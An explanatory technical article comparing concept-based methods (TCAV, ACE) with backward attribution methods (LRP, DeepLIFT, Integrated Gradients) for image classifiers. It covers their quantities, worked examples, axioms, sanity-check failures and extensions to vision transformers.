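# Concept-based explanation and backward attribution for image classifiers: what TCAV, ACE, LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explain, and where they disagree

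## What does each kind of explanation tell you?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "zebra", "cab" or "police van". Most classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training on labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rule a network uses to tell a zebra from a horse, and inspecting the numbers one by one does not reveal it. Explanation methods try to recover part of that rule from the trained network.

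Backward attribution methods start from the score of a single prediction and work back through the network, dividing the score among the pixels of the image. They include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015); DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017); and Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

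Concept-based explanation measures how patterns that people recognise, such as stripes, influence a whole class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which builds on TCAV.

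For the same classifier, backward attribution methods produce a heatmap over an image, while concept-based methods produce a list of concept scores. It helps to know what each output measures before asking which is right.

### Layers, activations, scores and gradients

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network processes them in a sequence of layers made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron typically computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to the result (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

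A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a photograph. A layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which form a vector, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Concept-based methods work in this space because recognisable patterns often correspond to directions in it. Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of successive layers and found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy on objects and other complex concepts rose in the later layers.

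The network's final step is to give each category a class score, also called a logit, and then convert the scores into probabilities. The gradient of a class score lists how fast that score changes as each input number increases slightly while the others stay fixed. One can calculate it with respect to the pixels or the activations of a middle layer.

### Three questions about one zebra

Suppose that a classifier gives a high zebra score to a photograph of a zebra standing in dry grass.

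Backward attribution is meant to show which pixels of a photograph account for, say, its zebra score. Bach and colleagues treat each image separately, giving a pixel a positive number if it is evidence for the class and a negative number if it is evidence against it. Colouring each pixel by its number gives a heatmap. LRP calculates the numbers by passing the score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total unchanged. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the photograph.

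A TCAV user starts with a hypothesis, for example that stripes matter for zebras. She collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and TCAV uses the network's activations on them to find a direction that represents "striped", called the concept activation vector (CAV). For every zebra photograph in a collection, TCAV then checks whether the zebra score rises when the activations move slightly in that direction. It reports the fraction of photographs for which the score rises, so any single photograph is only one case among many. The set of concept pictures can be small; Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept in one test.

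ACE looks for recurring patterns that matter to the classifier, so the user doesn't need to start with a hypothesis about which concept matters. The user supplies photographs of zebras, for example, about 50 in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues. The algorithm cuts the photographs into segments, groups segments that produce similar activations, and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. The user then looks at a group and decides what it shows, such as striped hide.

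| Method | Unit | Scope | Quantity | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | pixel | one image | contribution | the image, the class, a propagation rule |
| DeepLIFT | pixel | one image | contribution, relative to a baseline | the image, the class, a baseline |
| Integrated Gradients | pixel | one image | contribution, relative to a baseline | the image, the class, a baseline |
| TCAV | concept chosen by the user | a class | sensitivity (share of images where it is positive) | images of the class, concept examples, random images, a layer |
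| ACE | concept found by clustering segments | a class | sensitivity, through the TCAV score | images of the class, random images, a layer |

### Contribution and sensitivity

In ordinary speech "important" covers both contribution and sensitivity, yet they can rank the same inputs in opposite order. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example from finance. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

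$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

An extra dollar in the first investment adds \$1.05 to the result and an extra dollar in the second adds \$10, so the result is far more sensitive to the second. Suppose the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The first then contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000, and the second only \$10,000. She needs the sensitivities to decide where to put her next dollar, and the contributions to find out where her money came from.

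In a linear model like this one, contribution is just sensitivity multiplied by the amount present. Montavon and colleagues put the same idea in words: a feature is relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. Neural networks are not linear, and there the multiplication can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input to make the point:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

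The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the sensitivity is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input. But relative to a baseline of $x = 0$, the input has raised the output from 0 to 1, so its contribution is 1. If $x$ measured the amount of striped hide in view, stripes would account for this classifier's entire score, even though adding another stripe would not change it.

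Sensitivity can also be high where there is no evidence for the class. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses a photograph that a classifier correctly labels "rooster", in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird. A sensitivity heatmap marks pixels that would make the picture more or less rooster-like if they were changed. Changing the flowers could restore the hidden parts of the rooster and would probably raise the score, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Montavon and colleagues distinguish asking what makes an image "more/less a car" from asking what makes it a car.

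Older papers use "saliency map" for heatmaps of either sensitivity or contribution. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) mapped sensitivity, colouring pixels by the size of the class score's gradient, which indicates the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients aim to measure contribution, which always involves a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, they propose a black image to represent the cause's absence.

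TCAV measures sensitivity, or how the class score responds to a very small change in a photograph's activations. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, object that a high value shows only that the gradient lines up with the concept's direction, not how much the concept contributed to the decision. Moving towards the concept might raise a prediction from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92. The TCAV score also discards the size of each response and keeps only its sign. A score of 1.0 for "striped" therefore means that every zebra photograph in the collection would score higher with slightly more "striped" in its activations. Readers can easily mistake this for a claim that stripes supply most of the zebra score, which could be false.

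### One photograph or a whole class

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers a class or a whole model. In Schrouff and colleagues' medical example, a local explanation tells you why one patient received a diagnosis, and a global explanation tells you why a set of patients did.

Averaging many pixel heatmaps does not turn local explanations into a global one. The pixel 40 rows down and 60 columns across falls on a zebra's ear in one photograph and on grass or sky in the next, so its average does not describe any one feature. Kim and colleagues raise the same problem with two heatmaps of cats, one of which is brighter at the ears. A viewer still cannot tell how much ears matter for cats in general, and has to go through the pictures one at a time.

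Pooling relevance over regions partly solves this problem. Montavon and colleagues describe work by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who added up the relevance inside the box around an object and, separately, the relevance in the rest of the picture. These two totals mean the same thing in every photograph, so averaging them across photographs makes sense. However, someone has to specify in advance where the object is, and the two totals give much less detail than a heatmap.

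The words "local" and "global" can also describe the size of the change to the input, which can cause confusion. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution because it concerns tiny changes around the input, and contribution "global" attribution because it compares the input with a distant baseline. Both kinds of attribution concern a single image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the size of the change and the scope of the explanation as independent, and classes Integrated Gradients as local in scope even though it covers changes from tiny ones to switching features off. From here on, "local" and "global" refer only to scope.

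### Where and what

A heatmap of the zebra photograph might be bright all along the animal's flank. Those pixels show stripes, but they also show part of the outline of a large four-legged body, strong black-and-white contrast and the texture of short hair. The heatmap gives each pixel only one number, so it can't separate the model's response to the stripes from its response to other features in the same pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the hypothesis that attribution methods in general show where a model responds but leave people to guess what kind of feature it responds to. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) give this limitation as their reason for building a method that joins heatmaps to concepts.

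Sometimes a further experiment can narrow down the guess. Ghorbani and colleagues took the four most important patterns that ACE had found for a class and pasted examples of them at random on a blank image, 100 times per class. For 20 classes, including zebra, the classifier correctly labeled more than 80% of these images. It evidently did not need an intact body to recognize a zebra. A heatmap of an ordinary zebra photograph could not have shown this, because the stripes and the body appear together. The experiment shows that the patterns are sufficient, but a classifier may still use body shape when it is available.

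TCAV, by contrast, does not show which part of an image a concept's score comes from. Kim and colleagues describe its measure as a single number for a concept, calculated on a whole input or a set of inputs. If a zebra stands in front of a striped awning, a user cannot tell from the score for "striped" whether it reflects the awning or the animal. ACE offers a little more, since its concepts are groups of pieces cut out of real photographs and a user can look up where each piece came from. But its importance score applies to the whole group of pieces and the class, so it does not show how much a patch of hide contributed to the score of one particular zebra image.

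### When two explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with data scientists and a comparison of six explanation methods on four datasets. Of those interviewed, 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled approach that practitioners used to resolve the conflicts.

How much of this is real conflict is less clear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the most commonly reported kind, for example between a plain gradient map and KernelSHAP (a method that estimates contributions by switching combinations of features off), arises because the methods compute different quantities. It proposes a few checks before anyone reports a disagreement:

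- both methods should explain the same output number, in terms of features of the same size;
- they should treat absent features in the same way and use the same baseline;
- approximation error should be too small to account for the difference.

*GRANITE* (2026) includes a similar condition in its formal definition, which holds scope and feature type fixed because local and global explanations "describe fundamentally different aspects" of a model.

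By this standard, the zebra's heatmap and the TCAV score for "striped" cannot disagree, because they differ in unit, scope and quantity. Two heatmaps of the same photograph may not meet the standard either. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates pointwise explanations, which show the evidence for "zebra", from contrastive ones, which show the evidence for "zebra" over an alternative such as "horse". The original papers also explain different outputs. Bach and colleagues use a score that is zero at the point of greatest uncertainty, Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for an output between 0 and 1, and Kim and colleagues use the logit.

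People use explanations to settle practical questions, though, and a heatmap and a TCAV score can both be tested on the same question. Kim and colleagues created such a case with captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The caption usually named the object in some training sets and was often a wrong word in others, so a network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. The question is which of the two the network relied on more. A TCAV user can make one CAV for the object and another for the caption, then compare their scores. A heatmap user can look at several heatmaps of the class and judge by eye, or add up the contributions inside the caption strip and outside it. The experimenter can check either answer by testing the network on pictures without captions.

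Two explanations disagree when they lead to incompatible answers to the same question about the same classifier and set of images. People can also make mistakes when they turn an explanation's output into an answer, for example by misreading an accurate heatmap. Summing contributions favours regions with more pixels, and averaging them may reverse the result. A CAV made from captions may capture the caption strip's position or contrast as well as the words. Readers may also take "relied on" to mean either contribution or sensitivity, and the two can differ. A network whose cab score comes from the word "cab" may show almost no sensitivity to the caption once the score has levelled off.

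## How do LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients divide a prediction among pixels?

LRP and DeepLIFT work back through the network one layer at a time. LRP divides the class score, while DeepLIFT divides the difference between that score and the baseline's score. Integrated Gradients averages the score's gradient over a series of images between the baseline and the photograph, rather than applying a rule at each layer.

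The function $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose gradient is zero at $x = 2$, shows how much this matters. It is a small network with one input and one hidden neuron:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad F = 1 - h$$

The 1 in each formula is a bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. At $x = 2$ the hidden neuron is off, so $h = 0$ and the score is 1. The baseline $x = 0$ gives $h = 1$ and a score of 0.

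### LRP passes the score back

Bach and colleagues use the word "relevance" for the part of the score that a neuron accounts for. LRP sets the relevance of the chosen output to its score and splits it among the neurons in the layer below. It then splits their relevance in the same way, and continues down to the pixels. A neuron that feeds several neurons above it collects a share from each. The central requirement is conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer add up to the same total:

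$$f(x) = \cdots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \cdots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Here $R_d^{(1)}$ is the relevance of pixel $d$.

Many ways of splitting a prediction satisfy this equation, including bad ones. Bach and colleagues give the example of splitting a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so no pixel can count against the prediction. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints and offer several rules that meet them, at least approximately.

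All the rules use what each neuron received when the network classified the photograph. Neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and sends $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. Neuron $j$ adds up what it receives, together with its bias $b_j$, to get $z_j$, and applies a nonlinear function $g$ to the result. The basic rule returns neuron $j$'s relevance in the same proportions:

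$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, $z_j$ is tiny and the relevances can become enormous. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The cost is that some relevance leaks away, and a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs all of it. The alpha-beta rule avoids the leak by handling positive and negative inputs separately:

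$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The totals $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ contain only the positive and only the negative parts, including the bias. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, LRP ignores negative inputs. Giving them negative relevance requires a negative $\beta$. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) puts a minus sign before the second term and requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$, so its "$\alpha 2\beta 1$" corresponds to $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ here.

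Suppose a neuron without a bias receives 3, 2 and −1 from inputs A, B and C. Its output and relevance are both 4. The rules divide this relevance as follows, with a deliberately large $\varepsilon$ to make the lost relevance visible.

| Rule | A (sent 3) | B (sent 2) | C (sent −1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 4$ | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
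| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 4.8 | 3.2 | −4 | 4 |

Input C counts slightly against the neuron under the basic rule and not at all under one alpha-beta setting. Under the other setting, it counts against the neuron about as strongly as input A counts for it. These differences arise in a single layer, and the choice of rule recurs at many layers in a deep network.

Negative relevance can show which parts of an image count against a class. Bach and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and applied the basic rule to an image of a 2. The lower part of the digit received strongly positive relevance for both the "2" score and the "6" score, since both digits curve there. But the score for "6" was negative overall, because the upper arc of the 2, which a 6 lacks, received strongly negative relevance.

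In the one-input network at $x = 2$, the output starts with a relevance of 1. The hidden neuron contributed $0 \times (-1) = 0$ to the output, and the bias supplied the entire 1. The basic rule therefore gives the hidden neuron a share of $0/1$, and no relevance reaches $x$. Conservation fails because biases absorb relevance. Bach and colleagues note this and suggest redistributing the bias's relevance among the inputs if necessary. Here $x$ would receive the full 1 because it is the only input, but in a photograph, an even split would also credit pixels that had nothing to do with the score.

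### DeepLIFT passes back a difference

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* asks the user to choose a baseline, which it calls the reference. The network processes both the baseline and the photograph, and DeepLIFT records how much every activation differs between them. If $t$ is the output for the photograph and $t^0$ the output for the baseline, the contributions must add up to the difference:

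$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t = t - t^0$$

The paper's name for this form of completeness is "summation-to-delta".

DeepLIFT finds the contributions by working backwards through the network with multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change in the input, $m = C/\Delta x$. It resembles a gradient, but measures the slope between two points that may be far apart. Multipliers also combine as gradients do, by multiplying them along each route through the network and adding the products.

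For a weighted sum, an input's multiplier is its weight. The bias cancels because it is the same for the baseline and the photograph. For a nonlinear function $y = g(z)$, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta z$.

In the one-input network, moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ lowers the hidden neuron's weighted sum from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The three multipliers, from the input upwards, are:

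- $-1$, the weight on $x$;
- $(-1)/(-2) = 0.5$, from the Rescale rule;
- $-1$, the weight on $h$.

Their product is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives a contribution of 1. DeepLIFT accounts for the hidden neuron switching off between the baseline and $x = 2$, which the gradient at $x = 2$ cannot show.

Comparing the input with a distant baseline also prevents sudden jumps in the contributions. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs 0.01 at $x = 10.01$. At that point, gradient × input, a simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient, gives $x$ a contribution of 10.01 and the bias −10. Just below $x = 10$, it gives both zero. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a contribution of 0.01 at $x = 10.01$, and this contribution grows smoothly as $x$ increases.

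### Integrated Gradients follows a path between two images

Sundararajan and colleagues treat the network as a function $F$ and use nothing but its gradients. For a photograph $x$ and baseline $x'$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The expression in the brackets describes a straight path. With a black baseline, the photograph brightens evenly from black at $\alpha = 0$ to its normal brightness at $\alpha = 1$. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the pixel's total change. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the pixel attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the method satisfies completeness. The same calculation works with a layer's activations in place of pixels, which lets later methods apply it to concepts.

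In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ and 0 from $x = 1$ to $x = 2$. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them, so the average is 0.4 and the attribution is 0.8. With 25 steps, the attribution is 0.96. Completeness makes the error easy to detect, since the attributions should add up to a known number. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, and they recommend checking the total every time. A highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

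They chose the method because of the axioms it satisfies. They had concluded that experiments alone could not separate the faults of an explanation from those of the classifier or of artificially altered images. Their main axioms are:

- *Sensitivity(a)*: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Despite its name, this axiom is about contribution. The plain gradient violates it at $x = 2$.
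- *Sensitivity(b)*: a feature that never affects the function gets zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline's score.
- *Symmetry preservation*: two features that play the same role in the function, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

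DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both. The Rescale rule gives the same values for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$, because the first ReLU is in a different place. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks, but whether it does depends on the LRP rule. The basic rule gives 3 and −1 for both when biases keep their share of the relevance.

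Only attributions that integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input always satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. Among methods that use a single path, only Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight one, preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives Integrated Gradients from other combinations of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* agrees that these converging results strengthen the case for the method, but notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

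The axioms allow more than one way to divide an output among its inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1 and $x_2$ nothing, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives everything to the smaller input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* argues that this is misleading, since both inputs matter to a minimum, and adds a rule called RevealCancel that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

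### When the methods agree

Ancona and colleagues showed that one formula covers all these methods. Each method multiplies the input, or its difference from the baseline, by something like a gradient. The methods differ in the slope they use where the network applies a nonlinear function $g$ to a weighted sum $z$. In the table, $z'$ is the weighted sum for the baseline.

| Method | Slope at each nonlinearity | Share of $x$ in the one-input network |
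|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $g'(z)$, the slope at the photograph | 0 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | $g(z)/z$ | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $\big(g(z) - g(z')\big)/(z - z')$ | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | $g'(z)$ at every point on the path, averaged at the end | 1 |

For a ReLU, $g(z)/z$ equals the gradient, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. So in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the epsilon rule with a negligible $\varepsilon$ is the same as gradient × input. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches this result by a different derivation. The epsilon rule therefore doesn't escape flat regions in a ReLU network, as the zero in the table shows. This contradicts a remark by Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP, like DeepLIFT, escapes them by taking large steps from a baseline.

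The epsilon rule also matches DeepLIFT's Rescale rule if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and $g(0) = 0$, which holds for ReLU. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions in a ReLU network that meets these conditions. Without biases, dimming the whole photograph shrinks every weighted sum in proportion and never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays the same along the whole path. The one-input network fails to meet these conditions only because it has biases, as most image classifiers do.

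All the methods agree when a model is linear. Ancona and colleagues proved that attributions can correctly predict the effect of removing any set of pixels only if the model is linear. If two pixels matter only in combination, giving each pixel one number cannot describe both the effect of removing one and the effect of removing both.

One study compared the methods by removing random sets of features from a thousand inputs per dataset and checking how closely the change in output matched the sum of the removed features' attributions. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave very similar results on the image networks, so DeepLIFT can serve as a faster substitute there. Their results differed on a text network that multiplies activations together, where DeepLIFT also lost completeness. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether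 a pixel raised or lowered the score, and their heatmaps looked noisy.

The ratio $g(z)/z$ can become huge when $z$ is near zero if $g(0) \neq 0$, as with the sigmoid. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule then concentrated relevance on a few pixels and produced no meaningful heatmap.

### Choosing a baseline or a rule

The result for the one-input network at $x = 2$ also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 the attribution falls to 0.5, and with a baseline of 1 it is zero. Completeness holds in every case because the score being divided changes with the baseline.

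In photographs, the choice of baseline affects which pixels can receive credit. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both multiply by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel the same colour as the baseline gets zero. With a black baseline, a zebra's pure black stripes get no credit and the white stripes get all the credit for the pattern. A white baseline reverses this, even though the classifier and the photograph are the same.

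Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and the attributions might then reflect features of the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, but Sundararajan and colleagues say black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

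*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls the baseline DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinearities. It describes extensions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients that average over many baselines and divide the difference between the score and the average baseline score among the pixels. The result then depends less on one arbitrary image, but the user still has to choose which images to average over.

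LRP needs no second image, but the user has to choose a rule for each layer, and researchers often use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layer near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. The resulting heatmap depends on both the classifier and the rules, so anyone comparing two LRP heatmaps needs to know which rules produced each one.

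### What happens when the weights are random?

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, produced nearly the same heatmaps even with random weights.

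Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. On Inception V3, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. When they ranked pixels by the absolute size of their attributions, the rankings before and after were still similar, but with the signs kept, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and also found a rank correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients after randomising only the last layer. DeepLIFT's heatmaps changed as well.

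Much of the heatmap's resemblance to the image comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background keeps its shape in the heatmap because the background pixels are multiplied by zero, whatever the network does. When Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, the digits were still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients maps. A heatmap that traces an object is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise it, especially if the heatmap shows the size of each attribution but not its sign.

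Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem with several LRP rules, which is that after a few layers, the way relevance is divided hardly depends on where it started. They traced this to the shares that LRP passes down, which are all zero or positive when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. The left/right split after each of three layers is 60/40, 52/48 and 50.4/49.6 if all the relevance starts on the left, and 40/60, 48/52 and 49.6/50.4 if it all starts on the right.

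Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, long chains of such non-negative steps converge like this. The layers near the output then affect little more than the heatmap's overall brightness, even though they distinguish the classes. Applied to the image classifier VGG-16, this rule produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph.

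They also compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical heatmaps. The affected methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ had the same problem, and much larger values avoided it only by producing noisy heatmaps.

The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT passed the test. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it passes them back through the layers, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. Integrated Gradients doesn't modify the backward steps, so it doesn't have this problem.

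In ReLU networks, LRP's basic rule responds to the class, but it is the same as gradient × input and misses saturated features. The alpha-beta rules produce cleaner heatmaps, but these can stop depending on the class. Using the basic rule near the output and alpha-beta rules below it only partly fixes this problem. With this mixture, VGG-16 heatmaps did respond to randomised weights, but mainly by becoming brighter or darker in whole regions. The mixture did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, a deeper network. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not matter much in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features are predictive and the images contain no competing evidence.

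*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the randomisation test, arguing that its result depends on the images. If each image contains a single object, for instance, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object and so produce similar heatmaps.

The researchers built images with several objects and trained networks on tasks where only one of them determined the label. The heatmaps highlighted that object and clearly differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so failing the original test is not enough to reject a method. But this argument does not apply to the cat and spaniel result, because there the network was fully trained and only the class being explained changed.

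*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that heatmaps from modified backward rules show which information in the input the network used for its decision, and that their values are not scores for the inputs. This could explain why the heatmaps stay so similar. It would also mean giving up the claim that first made LRP attractive, that each pixel's number is its contribution to the class score.

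### LRP for vision transformers

Most of the networks in these tests were convolutional. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. The network calculates the attention weights from the image and multiplies them by other activations. The original LRP rules are designed for fixed weights, so they do not define how to divide relevance between two activations that are multiplied together.

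According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Chefer and colleagues combined LRP with gradients of the attention weights. Then, in 2024, Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, an attention-aware version of LRP cited in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025).

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which defines a rule for each elementary operation, such as a multiplication or a sum, instead of for each type of layer. Its rules cover all 779 operations in a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and all but one of the 31,465 operations across 15 models. This makes LRP much easier to apply to a new network, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting heatmaps are faithful.

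Conservation can also fail in transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) finds that two earlier LRP methods fail to conserve relevance in hierarchical vision transformers, which reduce the image's resolution in stages. The methods either stop at a layer they cannot handle or lose relevance without warning. They do conserve relevance in transformers without such stages.

The silent losses come from normalisation layers, whose output stays the same when all their inputs double. For any such layer, the inputs multiplied by their gradients sum to zero, so a rule that works like gradient × input passes on a total relevance of zero. *HiLRP* introduces rules to prevent this.

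Researchers usually test faithfulness by deleting patches. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and blanks them out one at a time, once from most to least important and once in the opposite order. If the heatmap is faithful, the classifier's score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The paper measures faithfulness as the difference between the areas under the two score curves.

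| Method | ImageNet | VOC (two classes) | COCO (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| LRP | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

LRP does much better than attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers without regard to the class. LRP does worse than AGCAM and BiCAM on all three datasets, though the gap with AGCAM is small. BiCAM is the paper's own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that in tests of this kind, a score may fall simply because the network has never seen an image with pieces missing.

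*HiLRP* compares 14 methods on 10 architectures and finds that no earlier method is reliable across all families of vision transformer. It also examines Faithfulness Correlation, a popular measure that, like the test by Ancona and colleagues, compares attributions with the effect of removing random sets of features. Its values were indistinguishable from noise wherever the researchers could calculate them, so a ranking based on this measure would not show which heatmap to trust.

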